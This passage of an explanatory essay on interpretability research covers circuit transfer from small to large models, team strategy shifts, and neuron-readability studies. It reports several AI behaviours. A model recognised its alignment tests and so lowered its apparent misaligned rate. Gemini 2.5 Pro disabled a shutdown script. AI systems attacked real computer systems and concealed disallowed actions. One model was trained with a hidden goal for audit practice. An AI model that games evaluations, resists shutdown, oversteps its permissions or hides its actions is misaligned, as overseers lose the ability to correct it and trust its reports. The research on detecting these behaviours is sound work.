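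Barez and colleagues list incompleteness, scalability and generalisability among the field's open problems. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may then fail unexpectedly. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a separate risk. An auditor who took the 35% circuit for the whole explanation would have this false confidence. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

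Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, is more pessimistic about guarantees. His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. In interview extracts from *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give robust guarantees, although partial understanding has already been useful for safety.

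### Familiar motifs as a source of hypotheses

Partial transfer is more useful if auditors only need the library to decide where to look. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 5,120 attention heads. If an auditor scores all of them for a familiar motif and keeps the top 2%, only about 102 heads are left to patch, and the number of pairs to check for connections falls by a factor of about 2,500.

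The auditor also gets predictions to test. If earlier heads direct the ones that copy the user's opinion, as they do in the small model, cutting that connection should stop the copying. If it doesn't, the auditor has lost a little time and learned that the large model works differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts predictions like this as a test of understanding. One of its examples is the claim that a single direction in a model's activity controls refusal, which predicts that removing the direction will make the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

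A search guided by known motifs will miss unknown ones, though. Someone who looked only for induction heads and function vector heads in Llama 3.3 70B would have missed the heads that filter lists. An auditor therefore also needs methods, such as attribution graphs, that don't start from a list of known motifs.

In one experiment that the DeepMind post describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal practised looking for it. Researchers could measure how much a library of small-model circuits helps by giving it to only some of the teams in such an experiment and comparing the two groups' success rates.

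### Why two research teams changed direction

The DeepMind team, which had traced the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla, published its post in December 2025. It announced that the team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and that it would measure progress by results on concrete tasks. The post gives three main reasons:

- Models have become far more capable, so researchers can now study worrying behaviours directly.
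- The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, its own included.
- Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of written reasoning.

It also lists obstacles to near-complete understanding, including superposition, approximation errors in learned features, and self-repair, which is an obstacle in small models too.

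Failed transfer from small models comes up in the post's advice on where to begin exploratory work, not among the main reasons. The advice excludes toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, which the team considers so far from frontier models that a researcher could easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team doesn't rule out such projects but holds them to a higher standard. This is more sceptical than Nanda was about small models after the Chinchilla study. An appendix to the post also states that much of the field's work "doesn't transfer well", but this refers to future AI systems that may differ fundamentally from today's language models.

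The team's main example of useful work didn't require a circuit. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers computed a direction for this recognition from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Despite years of work on them, learned features did no better.

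In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team said its main focus had been a long-term effort to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

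Lindsey first cites present needs. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors increasingly need to inspect a model's internal activity. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this. Lindsey does not list a failure of circuits to transfer among these reasons.

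Reading Gemini's written reasoning, one of DeepMind's preferred methods, solved the shutdown case. The trend that worries Lindsey, toward models that reason without writing, would make this method less useful. That makes it more important to examine models internally, though not necessarily through circuits from smaller ones. Both teams can do much of this work without a library because they can study the deployed model itself.

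Some readers thought the DeepMind team was giving up too much. One argued in a comment on the post that researchers rarely know in advance what a major discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team concedes that this might be true. It wants part of the field to keep pursuing basic science and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

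### If neurons are readable in the largest models

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in their neurons. Preliminary audits of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B split each neuron into two halves, its strong positive activity and its strong negative activity. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. However, the essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

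The essay also suggests that pessimistic findings from small models may not transfer. In 2023, a rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron in a small one-layer language model. Cammarata attributes the improvement since then to better tools and more modern models.

Cammarata retrained an improved version of an early image-recognition network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found it broadly interpretable at every size. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, one entry in a small-model library would often correspond to a group of more specialised neurons in a large model.

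The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides measurements for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks, called experts. On each pass through the model, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and the team tested them in three ways:

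- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which makes this a fairly easy test.
- Activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

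These results are more about the parts of a circuit than about whole circuits. The study traces which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. This can show, for example, that a neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. But a circuit for a task is a longer chain, usually including attention heads, and describing each neuron doesn't establish how the chain produces an answer. The measurements also don't show that a large model reuses a small model's circuits.

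If a large model's neurons were readable, auditors could examine it directly and would rely less on circuits from small models recurring in it. They would still need coverage, because a behaviour may be caused by many readable neurons acting together.

The essay drew strong criticism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. The companion study answers part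 of Potts's objection with data, but only for one model.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the number of neurons changes with size. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. The table covers the families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

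| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In larger models, the share of neurons needed was smaller, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the total number needed was higher. The study also found that Goodfire's figure of about 8% leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although a more efficient selection keeps only 12%.

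These counts are compatible with the claim that most neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but they show how many neurons there are to read. Someone tracing one behaviour in the largest Gemma 3 model may need only a small fraction of its 286,000 neurons, but someone trying to rule out a hidden aim can't know in advance which neurons to ignore.
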